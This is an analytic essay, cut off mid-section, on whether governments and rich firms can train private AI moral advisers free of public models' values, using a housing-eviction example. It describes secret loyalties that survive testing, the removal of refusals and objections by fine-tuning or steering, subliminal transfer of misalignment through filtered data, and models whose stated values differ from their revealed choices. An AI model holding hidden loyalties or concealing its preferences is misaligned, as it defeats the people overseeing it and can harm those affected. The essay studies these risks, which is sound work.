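# Privately trained AI moral advisers: whether states and large firms can escape the values of public models

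## What a public AI adviser's moral disposition is, and what escaping it would mean

A public AI adviser is an AI model that a company offers to the general public and that people consult for advice, including moral advice. Its maker has trained it to raise some moral considerations and refuse some requests, and most users have to accept those values. A state, a large firm or a very rich person can instead get a private adviser by training a model, altering an existing one or commissioning one. Whether a private adviser frees its owner from the values of the public models depends a good deal on what the owner wants to escape.

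A housing minister who wants to clear a settlement of several thousand families might ask a public adviser which streets to clear first, how many police to send and what the notices should say. The model might write the plan, write it but add that the families have nowhere to go and that the timetable leaves no room for appeals, or decline. Today's models already do the last two on smaller matters. The philosopher William MacAskill, interviewed by 80,000 Hours (2026) in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, gave the example of a user who wants help hiding an affair, and said that models "either just refuse to help or push back".

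Three layers of control could stand in the minister's way. The outermost is the supplier's usage terms, the contract that lists what customers may not do with the model. If the ministry breaks them, the supplier can close its account, regardless of how the model would have answered. The next layer is filters, separate programs that read questions and answers and block some of them. The innermost is the model's moral disposition, a settled tendency to raise certain moral considerations, reach certain verdicts and decline certain requests. Training leaves this disposition in the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

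A ministry can already use its own computers to run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, run and alter. It then has no account that the developer can suspend, and no filter unless it installs one. Some open-weight licences carry usage terms, but the developer cannot switch off the ministry's copy. But the weights the ministry downloads already include the model's moral disposition.

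### How the values get into a model

Developers build a model in stages, and more than one stage shapes its values. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work suggesting that moral concepts can form through statistical learning on text alone, although it calls these concepts brittle. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies in which government control of the media shaped models' output through their training data. On that evidence, a state can influence models it did not train.

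Post-training is the later stage of training, when developers give the pretrained model its manner, its skills and most of the values they intend it to have. One common method is fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, chosen set of examples. Another is to reward the answers that human or AI raters prefer. Developers usually aim at a specification, a document setting out how the model should behave and what it should value; some call theirs a constitution. A specification records what the developers intend and may be a poor guide to how the model behaves. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states that the company trains its models towards the document and that the models in use do not yet fully reflect it. According to MacAskill, only a handful of people inside the AI companies effectively set these dispositions.

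The system prompt comes last. It is a set of standing instructions that a product's developer places before every conversation. It is the easiest way to change how a model behaves, but its influence is limited. In OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every instruction has a level of authority, and the model is supposed to follow the higher level when instructions from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. A ministry that builds its own application on an OpenAI model counts as a developer. It can set the tone and the task for its civil servants, but OpenAI's hard safety boundaries take priority over the ministry's instructions.

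A resource holder that has the model's weights does not face this limit. It can fine-tune the model on examples of the advice it wants. It can also steer the model, which means changing its answers by altering its internal activity while it runs, without retraining. Other options are to train one model on the outputs of another, which is called distillation, or to start again from pretraining.

### Refusal, objection and verdict

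The minister might want only an answer. Escape then means that the model no longer refuses, and the minister can tolerate a paragraph about the families at the end of the plan. A minister who finds that paragraph tiresome, or fears that it will leak, also wants the model to leave out the objection. A more ambitious minister wants a model that judges the clearance to be right and can give reasons for it.

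Whether a model answers is separate from what its answers contain, and a model that answers everything can still object to everything. People often confuse the two because refusals are the part of a model's disposition that users notice most. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for the distinction. In the study, seven models were asked to agree or disagree with political propositions. The three Qwen models, from the Chinese firm Alibaba, gave a usable answer almost every time in nearly all the languages tested. They still leaned to one side, and the largest leaned strongly.

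A model can also stop voicing objections while its moral judgement still shapes its advice. If the ministry's system prompt forbids moral comment, the model's plan may contain no objection but still put rehousing ahead of demolition, estimate the cost of compensation that nobody asked about, and list "harm to children" among the risks. To find out whether the judgement is gone, the ministry would have to question the model directly or compare its plans with those of another model.

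MacAskill describes a spectrum from wholly obedient AI, which he compares to a hammer, to AI with goals entirely its own. A model that never refuses or objects is close to the obedient end. A model that argues for the eviction is further from it, because it has a moral disposition that is as definite as any public adviser's but different. The model's owner must somehow instil that disposition, and experiments are needed to show whether training can do so without impairing the model's judgement elsewhere.

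### Whether the public models share a disposition

All this assumes that public models have some moral values in common. If they differed as widely as people do, a minister who disliked one could try another.

The best evidence that the models are alike is in *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026). The team collected 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice on work, money, study, relationships and ethics, and turned them into 15,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question offered four courses of action expressing different values from a standard list of ten, such as security, benevolence, tradition and power. Ten models answered, five from American companies and five from Chinese ones. The team calculated how often each model chose each value, then correlated the resulting ten-number profiles. The correlation between every pair of models was between 0.99 and 1.00. Among 47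 American participants, the correlations ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

The result is striking but weaker than it looks. Because the correlation compares overall profiles, two models could disagree about a fair number of dilemmas and still match almost perfectly. Each participant answered only about 110 questions, so chance affects the human profiles more than the models'. Two of the ten models, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5, wrote all the options, which may have made the actions for some values more sensible than those for others. The models' average profile also correlated at 0.99 with the participants' average profile. Insofar as the models have a common disposition on everyday matters, its priorities look a lot like those of the average American respondent.

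Two other papers point the same way with different methods. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports that frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, agreed on a case's moral label about 91% of the time on average and mostly sided with the human majority. But they chose different grounds for those labels than people did, which is a reason not to infer a model's objections from its verdict. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) tested ten frontier models from nine providers on some 29,000 choices between acts and rated the acts by the moral concern they involve. Sanctity rated lowest for all ten models, and authority highest for eight. The gaps are small. On the Elo scale used for these ratings, authority averages 47 rating points above sanctity, a gap that in chess would give the stronger player about 57% of the points.

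The evidence on politics is more mixed. Gurgurov and colleagues gave the Political Compass Test to seven open-weight models from three families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Aya Expanse) in 14 languages. The test uses responses to 62 propositions to place a respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Because small changes in wording can change a model's answer, they presented each proposition with 11 differently phrased prompts.

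In all three families, the larger models leaned further towards the libertarian left. The answers of the smaller Aya model, with 8 billion weights, fell in several quadrants depending on the language, while nearly all those of the 32-billion-weight version formed a tight cluster on the libertarian left. Some of the strongest leanings appeared in English. Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian were partial exceptions to the trend, and the small Aya model's answers in Turkish were firmly on the authoritarian right. The team suggests that news, academic writing and social media tilt to the left, especially in English, and that bigger models absorb more of this tilt.

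If that held for the most capable models, a resource holder who wanted the best adviser would also get the strongest leaning. But three model families are weak evidence for such a rule, and the largest model in the sample had 70 billion weights, well short of the frontier. The test's users also admit that it reflects Western politics and forces a choice that a model might never make in ordinary use. A political leaning is also only part of a moral disposition, since someone on the libertarian left can still think a particular eviction is justified.

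Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, avoided questionnaires for this reason. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported, without revealing that they were interested in opinions. Then, in a new conversation, they showed each model its own description and asked it to rate, on a five-point scale, how favourably the description portrayed the person. Tags on each person, such as "equality" or "nationalisation", let them add up the scores by theme.

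Western models gave relatively high ratings to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, while Russian models favoured people associated with nationalisation and traditional morality. Compared with Chinese models questioned in Chinese, American models questioned in English gave much higher ratings mostly to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Models from the same country also differed. Among the American models, Google's Gemini rated progressive figures most highly and xAI's Grok rated them lowest.

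The evidence that models take after their creators is less clear than the title suggests. The team inferred the creators' views from region and reputation rather than measuring them, and it says outright that it did not try to identify causes. Region and language are hard to separate, since a Russian company trains on more Russian text. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resembled Grok more than Gemini, which does not fit well with the popular image of those firms. The queries also date from late 2024, so the models are now old. The team called the scores "moral assessments" in the first version of the paper (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), but described them as sentiment towards a person in the journal version of January 2026, which is more modest and probably more accurate. Tijl De Bie, one of the team, told Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their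 creators*, that the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation" but could add up at the scale on which people use these models.

A single model can also take different positions with different users. *LLMs are ideological chameleons* found that models answering questions about Brazilian politics moved towards whatever political identity the user declared. A minister who mentions his party at the start may already get more sympathetic answers without paying for a private model.

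These findings conflict less than they appear to. Public models seem to rank values similarly when someone asks what to do about a boss or a sister, but to differ over named politicians and contested causes, where the maker's country and the language of the question both affect the answer. A mass eviction raises both kinds of question. Hardly any public model is likely to treat the families' homelessness as unimportant, so on that point the minister would meet much the same resistance whichever one he used. If he presents the clearance as a question of public order or national development, switching supplier or language might reduce the resistance somewhat without any private training.

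### Why it matters who advises the powerful

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give the larger reason to care in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill works. They ask whether most people with power would come to understand correctly what makes the future good, and would be motivated to bring it about. They call this "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence". Forethought's summary, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, describes accuracy as decision-makers avoiding all major moral mistakes.

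Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the last condition strictly, to people who want to do what is best, whatever that proves to be. A minister who clears the settlement because he thinks it best for the city has this motive if he would stop on learning otherwise, but not if he would carry on regardless, even if the clearance happened to be right. They ask their question about "reasonably good conditions", in which nothing major, such as an early and irreversible choice, prevents a very good future. If convergence were likely under those conditions, they note, even a world dictator might well end up doing good. They doubt that convergence is likely, in part because people with power may prefer advisers who already share their outlook, as Forethought observes of politicians today.

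A minister can learn from an adviser's objection that he is wrong about something he never thought to ask. If resource holders can remove such objections, the people whose mistakes do the most harm can most easily stop hearing about them. The public models may still be wrong. Their common disposition seems to lie near the average of what people already choose, tilted by the training text and their makers, and an average can contain a serious moral mistake. A private adviser could in principle lead its owner out of such a mistake as well as into one.

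## The view that money buys whatever adviser its owner wants

On one view, the housing ministry can get an adviser with different values if it has enough money to pay for different training. It could order a model that never mentions the families, or one that argues for the clearance, much as the minister could hire a chief of staff who did either.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's Forethought essay gives the best reasons for expecting people to want such advisers, but it is about moral convergence and does not work out what a private model would cost.

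### What the buyer wants

MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that politicians who pick like-minded advisers ask them how to carry out a shared worldview, not whether it is badly mistaken. A minister who has decided on a clearance will look for planners, lawyers and police officers, and is unlikely to appoint someone to tell him that his idea of a good city is wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people may treat AI the same way and rely on different superintelligent advisers, "trained in different ways, and with different personalities". People who began with similar values could then diverge widely.

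In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse model moral reflection as a set of independent random walks on a plane, all from one starting point. The expected distance between two walkers grows with the square root of time, so four times as much reflection doubles it. But if two ministers consulted the same public AI model, their reflection would not be independent, because the model would tend to push both in the same direction. It would be closer to independent if each consulted a separate, privately trained model.

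Whether someone wants an adviser that might contradict him depends on his motive. MacAskill and Moorhouse say convergence requires people to want whatever proves to be best, which philosophers call wanting the good *de dicto*. A person wants the good *de re* if he wants a particular thing that he happens to think is good. They illustrate the distinction with a man who asks to speak to the manager. If he has a complaint, his desire is *de dicto*: he wants whoever the manager is, and may go to some trouble to find out who that is. If he wants to see a friend who happens to be the manager, his desire is *de re*, and a different manager is no use to him.

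A minister who wants the best policy, whatever it is, has a reason to pay for an adviser that can tell him he is wrong. One who simply wants the settlement gone has no such reason, because moral objections would only slow him down. MacAskill and Moorhouse think most people are closer to the second minister, in that they want more of the things they like, including their own power.

Some buyers would want moral reasoning only within limits. A religious ministry might pay for an adviser that thinks hard about eviction within the faith but never questions the faith itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some people to reflect in this way, without questioning a religion, environmentalism or the priority of one group of humans. Others might ignore the results of reflection altogether. For example, someone buying his partner a birthday present may suspect that, after years of honest thought, he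 could no longer justify favouring his partner over a stranger, but he will probably still buy the present.

Even people who would be moved by moral advice also have a reason to avoid it. Internalists about moral judgement hold that believing an act is wrong necessarily gives a person some motive not to do it. If they are right, a minister who came to believe the eviction was wrong would become less willing to go through with it. If he can foresee this, he has a reason not to form the belief, and an adviser that never raises the matter helps him avoid it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that something similar may explain why people dislike lectures about their duty to give to charity.

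Externalists deny that moral beliefs necessarily motivate the people who hold them. On their view, the minister could hear the objection, sincerely agree with it and sign the order anyway. He would then have less need of a private adviser, though the public one would have done little to help the families. So this argument for demand for private advisers depends on moral beliefs usually providing some motivation to act on them.

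An owner may also get more correction than he wanted. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that much moral disagreement comes from disagreement about facts, or from errors in reasoning that people recognise once someone points them out. Suppose the minister wants the clearance because he thinks it will reduce disease. If his private adviser reports that the displaced families will spread the disease to three other districts, he may drop the plan without hearing any ethical argument. Training the adviser to hide such facts would make it worse at its job. But facts will do little to change the mind of a minister who wants the land whatever happens to the people on it.

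This reasoning rests on assumptions about what people are like, with little data behind it. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% real return, and that they give away roughly $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. They treat this as weak evidence that greater wealth will not make people devote a much larger share of it to altruism. One reason it is weak is that, by their own estimate, giving makes up perhaps 20–50% of what billionaires spend, a much larger share than of what they earn. Another is that a billionaire who gives little to charity may still be happy to listen to moral advice.

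### Advisers loyal to one person

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns about a more extreme product, AI systems that are loyal to one person or a small group. Anyone who wants to seize or keep power has always needed many other people, such as soldiers and officials, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems loyal only to a head of state or a company's chief executive do that work instead, the leader no longer needs those people's consent.

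The loyalty might be open or secret. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that someone with enough control over training could give a model a hidden loyalty that survives testing, and that the model might pass it on to later models it helps build. They are warning about more capable systems, not describing something anyone has built.

They are mainly worried about systems that act, but loyal and obedient advisers would also differ. An obedient model would write the clearance plan and leave out the objections. A loyal model would judge the plan by whether it helped the minister. It might warn him that a colleague was using the plan to damage him, which he would probably find more useful than silence.

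Secret loyalty is a problem for the buyer too. A ministry that commissions a model from a contractor may receive one that is secretly loyal to the contractor. The ministry would then have paid for the adviser the contractor wanted, and it needs enough expertise of its own to detect this.

### The argument in five premises

The whole case can be put as an argument:

1. Training fixes a model's moral disposition, so different training can produce a different one.
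2. Resource holders can afford that training.
3. The resulting model is good enough to rely on.
4. Nobody can stop them.
5. Some of them want such a model.

If all five conditions are true of the same resource holder, it can and probably will escape the values of the public models. A state that wants a private adviser but has no engineers does not get one, even if a firm elsewhere has engineers but is content with a public model.

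Among thousands of ministers, executives and billionaires, a few will surely want an adviser that takes their side, even if MacAskill and Moorhouse are too pessimistic about the rest. This premise is hard to deny, but the other four are all in dispute.

The claim about training is easy to accept if the minister only wants to stop the refusals, but harder to accept if he wants a model that sincerely argues for eviction and still has sound judgement about everything else. Critics can also argue that a private model built from a public one may keep much of the public model's morality.

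This is also a problem for the claim about cost. Fine-tuning an open-weight model is far cheaper than pretraining a frontier model, but the open-weight model already has someone else's values. A defender of the argument therefore cannot assume that pretraining a model to avoid those values would cost as little as fine-tuning.

How capable the model must be depends on its job. A mediocre model can write speeches in favour of the clearance, but foreseeing riots, lawsuits and the collapse of a contractor takes a better one. Suppliers, employees and legislators might all try to stop the buyer, and the Pentagon's dealings with AI companies are an early test of whether a rich state can overcome such resistance.

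### Why a few buyers would matter

The argument does not depend on there being many buyers. Suppose that 20 actors control 60% of the world's resources in equal shares, so that each has 3%. If 15 of them use private advisers, 15 × 3% = 45% of the world's resources escape the advice of public models. Two more buyers would raise the share to 51%. If one person directs each of the original 15 actors, only 15 of about eight billion people have escaped that advice, or roughly one in 530 million, and a survey of how people use AI would miss them.

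These figures are invented, and 15 out of 20 is a lot. Suppose instead that training works as the argument requires, and that each of the other four conditions holds for 16 of the 20 actors. If the conditions are independent, all four hold for 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, of the actors, which is about eight actors with a quarter of the world's resources. If the same 16 actors meet all four conditions, they hold 48% of the world's resources. Actors who can afford a model are probably also hard to stop, which favours a higher figure, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to be the ones who most want to escape.

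The calculation also assumes that everyone in a state uses the same adviser. A president may have a private adviser while the officials who spend the budget keep consulting public models. A private adviser may also agree with the public models on most questions, in which case switching to it would change little. The 45% is best understood as the share of resources that private advice could redirect.

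MacAskill and Davidson argue in *The importance of AI character* that how obedient, honest, cooperative or altruistic AI systems are will have a big effect on how well the future goes. If the largest buyers can order a character to suit themselves, the character that AI companies choose for public models will still affect nearly everyone, but the exceptions will be unusually powerful people. The values of public models would then seem to matter less if we count resources instead of people.

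### Whether the others could bargain

MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a reply to this view, although they were not writing about private advisers. They argue that things could go very well even if most powerful people had poor values, provided that a minority had accurate moral beliefs, cared enough to spend most of its resources on them and could trade with the rest. They set the minimum at about one person in a million, weighted by power, or around 8,000 people in today's population. Their standard for a very good outcome is demanding. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) calls a future "mostly-great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one, and "near-best" if it has at least 90%.

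MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the minority to a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He has a tiny share of the world's wealth, but he can acquire most of the coins because their owners would rather have his money. Moral trade works in the same way when one side cares much more about something than the other. The minister wants the riverfront and does not much mind where the families live. A foundation that cares where they live could offer to build the new homes if he delays the clearance until they are ready. He could accept the offer and keep his private adviser.

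Before the essay, Tomasik (2013) argued in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that rivals with different values may each do better in expectation by compromising than by fighting for everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse extend this idea to the distant future. People with common-sense values might take the Milky Way and leave other galaxies to total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, so that both groups would get nearly all they wanted.

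For this to work, the parties have to want different things. Trade is least promising when everyone's preferences are linear in resources, so that each extra unit is worth as much to them as the last. The minister's riverfront is finite, but an owner who wants ever more land for its own sake has nothing to spare. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such preferences to become more common as people grow rich enough to satisfy their other wants. Their rough guess is that altruists' share of the people with roughly linear preferences will be about ten times their share of the population. If one person in a thousand is altruistic, altruists would make up about 1% of that group. Similar values do not necessarily help. Two groups that both prize worship but have different gods may gain less from a deal with each other than either would from a deal with environmentalists.

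Power also has to remain fairly widely spread. MacAskill argues in *How to make the future better* that a dictator probably will not have good moral views, "and then there's no one else to trade with". Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* adds that concentrated power probably means fewer value systems among those who hold it. If public models draw everyone towards the same average, differently trained private advisers could help by preserving some of the variety that trade depends on. That variety would do little good, though, unless at least one of the resulting views was accurate.

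The parties must be able to rely on their agreements. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that superintelligence will make contracts unbreakable and the cost of negotiating them tiny. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* points out that common law typically does not enforce contracts over future income at present, and proposes advanced AI as an arbiter that both sides trust. A private adviser is badly suited to that role, because the other side has good reason to think it was trained to favour its owner. Private advice could also prevent some deals from being proposed at all. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* argues that certain bargains, like insurance, benefit both parties only while they share the same uncertainty about the future. An owner whose adviser forecasts better than everyone else's no longer shares that uncertainty.

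Threats are the greatest danger. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been involved. The minister could likewise threaten to clear a second settlement unless the foundation pays him.

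A few threats can do great damage if carried out. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, executed threats use up 1% of all resources. Suppose a future that uses all resources well is worth 100. If bad things count as much as good ones, the other 99% produces 99 and the threats subtract 1, leaving 98. If bad things count a hundred times as much, the threats subtract 100 and the total is −1, so the future is worse than nothing even though 99% of resources went to good ends.

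People with accurate moral views may also be less willing to make threats. They could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. Private advisers could widen this disadvantage, because a public model might object to a plan for extortion, while the owner of a private one can try to train that objection away. The law offers limited protection. Most legal systems punish threats to commit crimes, but MacAskill and Moorhouse note that none so far bans every threat that would destroy value, which suggests that it is hard to define which threats to ban. They admit that they have not studied threats in much depth.

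The reply therefore works best against owners who want something limited and will keep a bargain, and worst against owners prepared to extort. MacAskill thinks trade is the most likely way to reach a near-best future. But his best guess, in Forethought's summary, is that if humanity survives, the future's expected value is something like 5–10% of what it could be.

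## The view that a private model inherits much of the public models' morality

A rival view is that the ministry would get much of the public models' morality whether it wanted it or not. Its private model would learn from much the same human writing as the public models, and its engineers would probably start from a public model or train on its answers. They could change the adviser's behaviour on clearances, but most of its other values would still come from those sources.

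### Moral concepts in the shared text

A model that helps to plan evictions has to learn what an eviction is, and people rarely write about evictions without judging them. Novels, court rulings and newspaper reports usually treat the loss of a home as a harm, even when they defend the eviction. To predict such text, the model has to learn what people call cruel or unfair, because those judgments affect which words come next.

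*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* provides evidence that this happens before a developer tries to teach any values. The team compared seven base models, which have only been pretrained, with their post-trained versions. They showed each model scenarios about five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They obtained a "care" direction, for example, by subtracting the model's average internal activity on contrasting scenarios from its activity on the care scenarios. They then tested whether Reddit posts that people had labelled as about care lay further along this direction than a baseline about ordinary social norms.

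The directions separated the posts in all 35 combinations of base model and moral concern. Post-training changed this existing structure. For example, it made care more distinct in the small Llama model and all five concerns less distinct in the smallest Qwen model.

The separation could be slight, since the lowest score the team reports across all 35 cases is just above 0.55, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. A model can also recognise care without giving it any weight. The team could raise or lower the models' answers to a moral questionnaire by steering along these directions, so models with the same concepts can still reach different verdicts.

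A state could try to remove everything that treats eviction as a harm from its training text, but its adviser would then struggle to foresee why the families might riot or a judge might halt the work. The minister needs the adviser to know what other people will object to, even if he never wants it to object itself. Almost any owner therefore has a practical reason to keep the moral concepts, and to keep common moral judgments as facts about what people believe.

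### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation could pass on a public model's moral concerns as well as its concepts. The ministry's engineers might have a public adviser, the "teacher", answer many thousands of questions and then train their own model, the "student", to give the same answers. If the teacher keeps mentioning that the families have nowhere to go, the student will learn to mention it too. The obvious remedy is to delete those passages before training.

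Experiments on "subliminal learning", which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, suggest that deletion may not be enough. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Experimenters give a teacher model a system prompt saying that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but such numbers. They then fine-tune a student model on the remaining answers, without the system prompt, and ask it to name its favourite animal. The student sometimes acquires the teacher's preference for cats, although its training data never mentioned them.

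Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In an open-weight Qwen model, they found it for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes but not for other animals. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites later experiments in which a student model acquired misalignment in the same way. Misalignment is a tendency towards harmful behaviour, which is closer to a moral disposition than a preference for an animal is.

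Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the teacher and student sharing a starting model, and found no transfer between models that started from different random weights. A simplified case shows why a shared start would matter. Suppose the teacher's weights are the student's weights plus a small change, Δ, and let J be the matrix of how much each output changes with each weight. On any set of prompts, the two models' outputs then differ by about JΔ. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The dot product of that direction with Δ is |JΔ|², which cannot be negative, so imitating the teacher on any subject, even random numbers, tends to pull the student towards the teacher's weights as a whole, including whatever made the teacher favour cats. The argument does not apply if the two models started from unrelated weights.

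Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared starting model helps subliminal learning a great deal but is not necessary. In their number experiments with small Pythia models, 97% of students with the same base model as the teacher favoured the target animal more than every control student did, and the median gain was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their initial weights and the order of their training text, only 19% of students did so, and the median gain was 0.8 points.

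The gap largely disappeared when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, which carry more information than the words alone. A preference for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. This is easier to explain than the result with numbers, because the probabilities can include those of animal names. When Tang and colleagues removed the animal names from the comparison, transfer fell sharply.

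Nief and colleagues consider the whole effect fragile. They attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, and report that it vanishes when all the weights are trained. It also depended on the prompt. In one test, a student model named wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt. But Tang and colleagues and *Subliminal Steering* both found transfer when all the weights were trained, so LoRA cannot be the full explanation.

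Hidden inheritance is therefore most likely when the ministry fine-tunes a model, such as an open-weight one, on examples written by a copy of the same model. If it trains its own separate model on text from a public adviser, the visible content of the answers probably matters much more. In either case, the student picks up whatever traits the teacher has, so if the engineers first altered the teacher to favour clearances, subliminal learning could help spread the minister's values instead.

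### Whether capable models come to prefer the same things

An owner who avoids distillation might still end up with a model whose values resemble those of public models, if capable models tend to develop similar preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They repeatedly asked the models to choose between two outcomes, presenting each pair in both orders.

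The team then looked for a set of scores, or utilities, that would predict each model's choices. Each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a spread σₓ, which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model prefers x to y is Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 50% if the averages are equal and 84% if μₓ is higher by one unit of the combined spread. The better a single set of scores predicts the choices, the more coherent the model's preferences are.

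More capable models, as measured by a standard knowledge test, had more coherent preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. More capable models also had more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues call "utility convergence". They suggest that overlapping pretraining data causes it, but they did not test this hypothesis.

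If models' values converge as the models become more capable, a better private adviser would also be harder to distinguish morally from a public one. But some of the measured convergence may come from the way similarity is measured. Suppose two models have identical preferences, but half the variation in each model's scores is random noise. Their measured similarity would be only about 0.5. If the noise fell to 5%, the similarity would rise to about 0.95, although neither model's preferences had changed. Weaker models do answer less consistently, so they would look less alike than stronger models even if their preferences were just as similar.

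Later work has also questioned whether models' values are coherent. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent model should choose an outcome at least as often when it becomes more attractive. With reasoning switched off, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41% of cases and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini in 54%. Reasoning raised the figures to 59% and 74%. The test is strict, since one small dip across seven versions counts as a failure, but that does not explain why the larger model did worse in both settings.

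Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to make such choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ordering of outcomes remained stable, but rankings within a single subject changed. The rates at which models traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) also reports a stable core of values in advanced models, but describes the values they express as a distribution because answers vary when the same question is repeated.

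Greater size does not seem to produce agreement on rights either. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared at least three model sizes in each of the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families and found no systematic link between a model's size and how readily it endorses limits on human rights.

The minister can probably expect any capable model to rank an outcome where families are housed above one where they are homeless. But he already knows that homelessness is bad, and his decision depends on how much of it he will accept in exchange for a new riverfront. Models' answers to questions about such trade-offs are the least stable, so an owner has plenty of room to influence them.

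### Whether good reasoning leads to the moral truth

A philosophical version of the view supposes that there are moral truths, and that a good enough reasoner would discover them from almost any starting point, even without shared text. An owner who wants excellent advice needs an excellent reasoner. On this view, if the clearance is morally wrong, the adviser will work that out just as it would find an error in the budget, whatever its owner intended.

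The agreement among today's models does little to support this view. Agreement between independent inquirers is evidence that they have found a truth, but these models are not independent, because they learn from the same text and sometimes from each other. Some of what they agree on is also implausible as a moral truth. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices implied trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

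Agreement among people is not much better evidence. In Forethought's essay on convergence, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people with very different values agree about goods such as health and wealth because these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter will both want hospitals, but they may want different things once technology lets each pursue their ideal directly. People also conform under pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after the US government pressed it to, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

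MacAskill and Moorhouse think convergence is more likely if moral realism is true, meaning that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. But they expect the correct view to strike most people as strange, even alien. A private adviser that discovered this view might disagree with the public models as much as with the minister. The owner would then have less control over the adviser, but it still wouldn't share the public models' morality.

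If realism is false, there is less reason to expect convergence. On a simple subjectivist view, what is better for a person is whatever that person prefers. More sophisticated versions appeal to what the person would prefer after ideal reflection, but people can reflect in different ways. They must decide how much to trust their first intuitions, which arguments should persuade them and how far to move from their original views. Two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on what pleasure is and which experiences contain the most of it. An owner who trains an adviser can influence many of these choices, and two advisers could reason without error and still disagree.

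### What the model knows, says and favours

Even if moral realism is true and the adviser reasons perfectly, the minister may never hear its conclusion. A model's ability to work out a conclusion, its disposition to state it, and the outcomes its choices favour are separate, and training can affect them differently.

There is evidence that existing models do not always act on the values they state. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly, although its choices between outcomes show that it does. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites other studies that found large gaps between the values models state and those they act on. A model might likewise be able to explain every argument against the clearance but never raise one unless asked.

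An owner who wants to avoid hearing an objection therefore needs to control only what the model says. He does not have to change which outcomes it favours or weaken its moral reasoning. Weakening that reasoning would work against him if he also relies on it to predict how judges and residents will react.

He might still want to, because those preferences can affect the advice. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest measured utility more than 60% of the time. A silenced adviser that favours the families may therefore still bias its plans towards them.

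Internalism about moral judgement is the view that anyone who judges an act to be wrong has some motive not to do it. If this were true of AI models, the owner's task would be harder, because an adviser that worked out that the clearance was wrong would have some motive against it. But that motive could be weak, and training could give the model a stronger one to serve the minister.

### What survives if fine-tuning works

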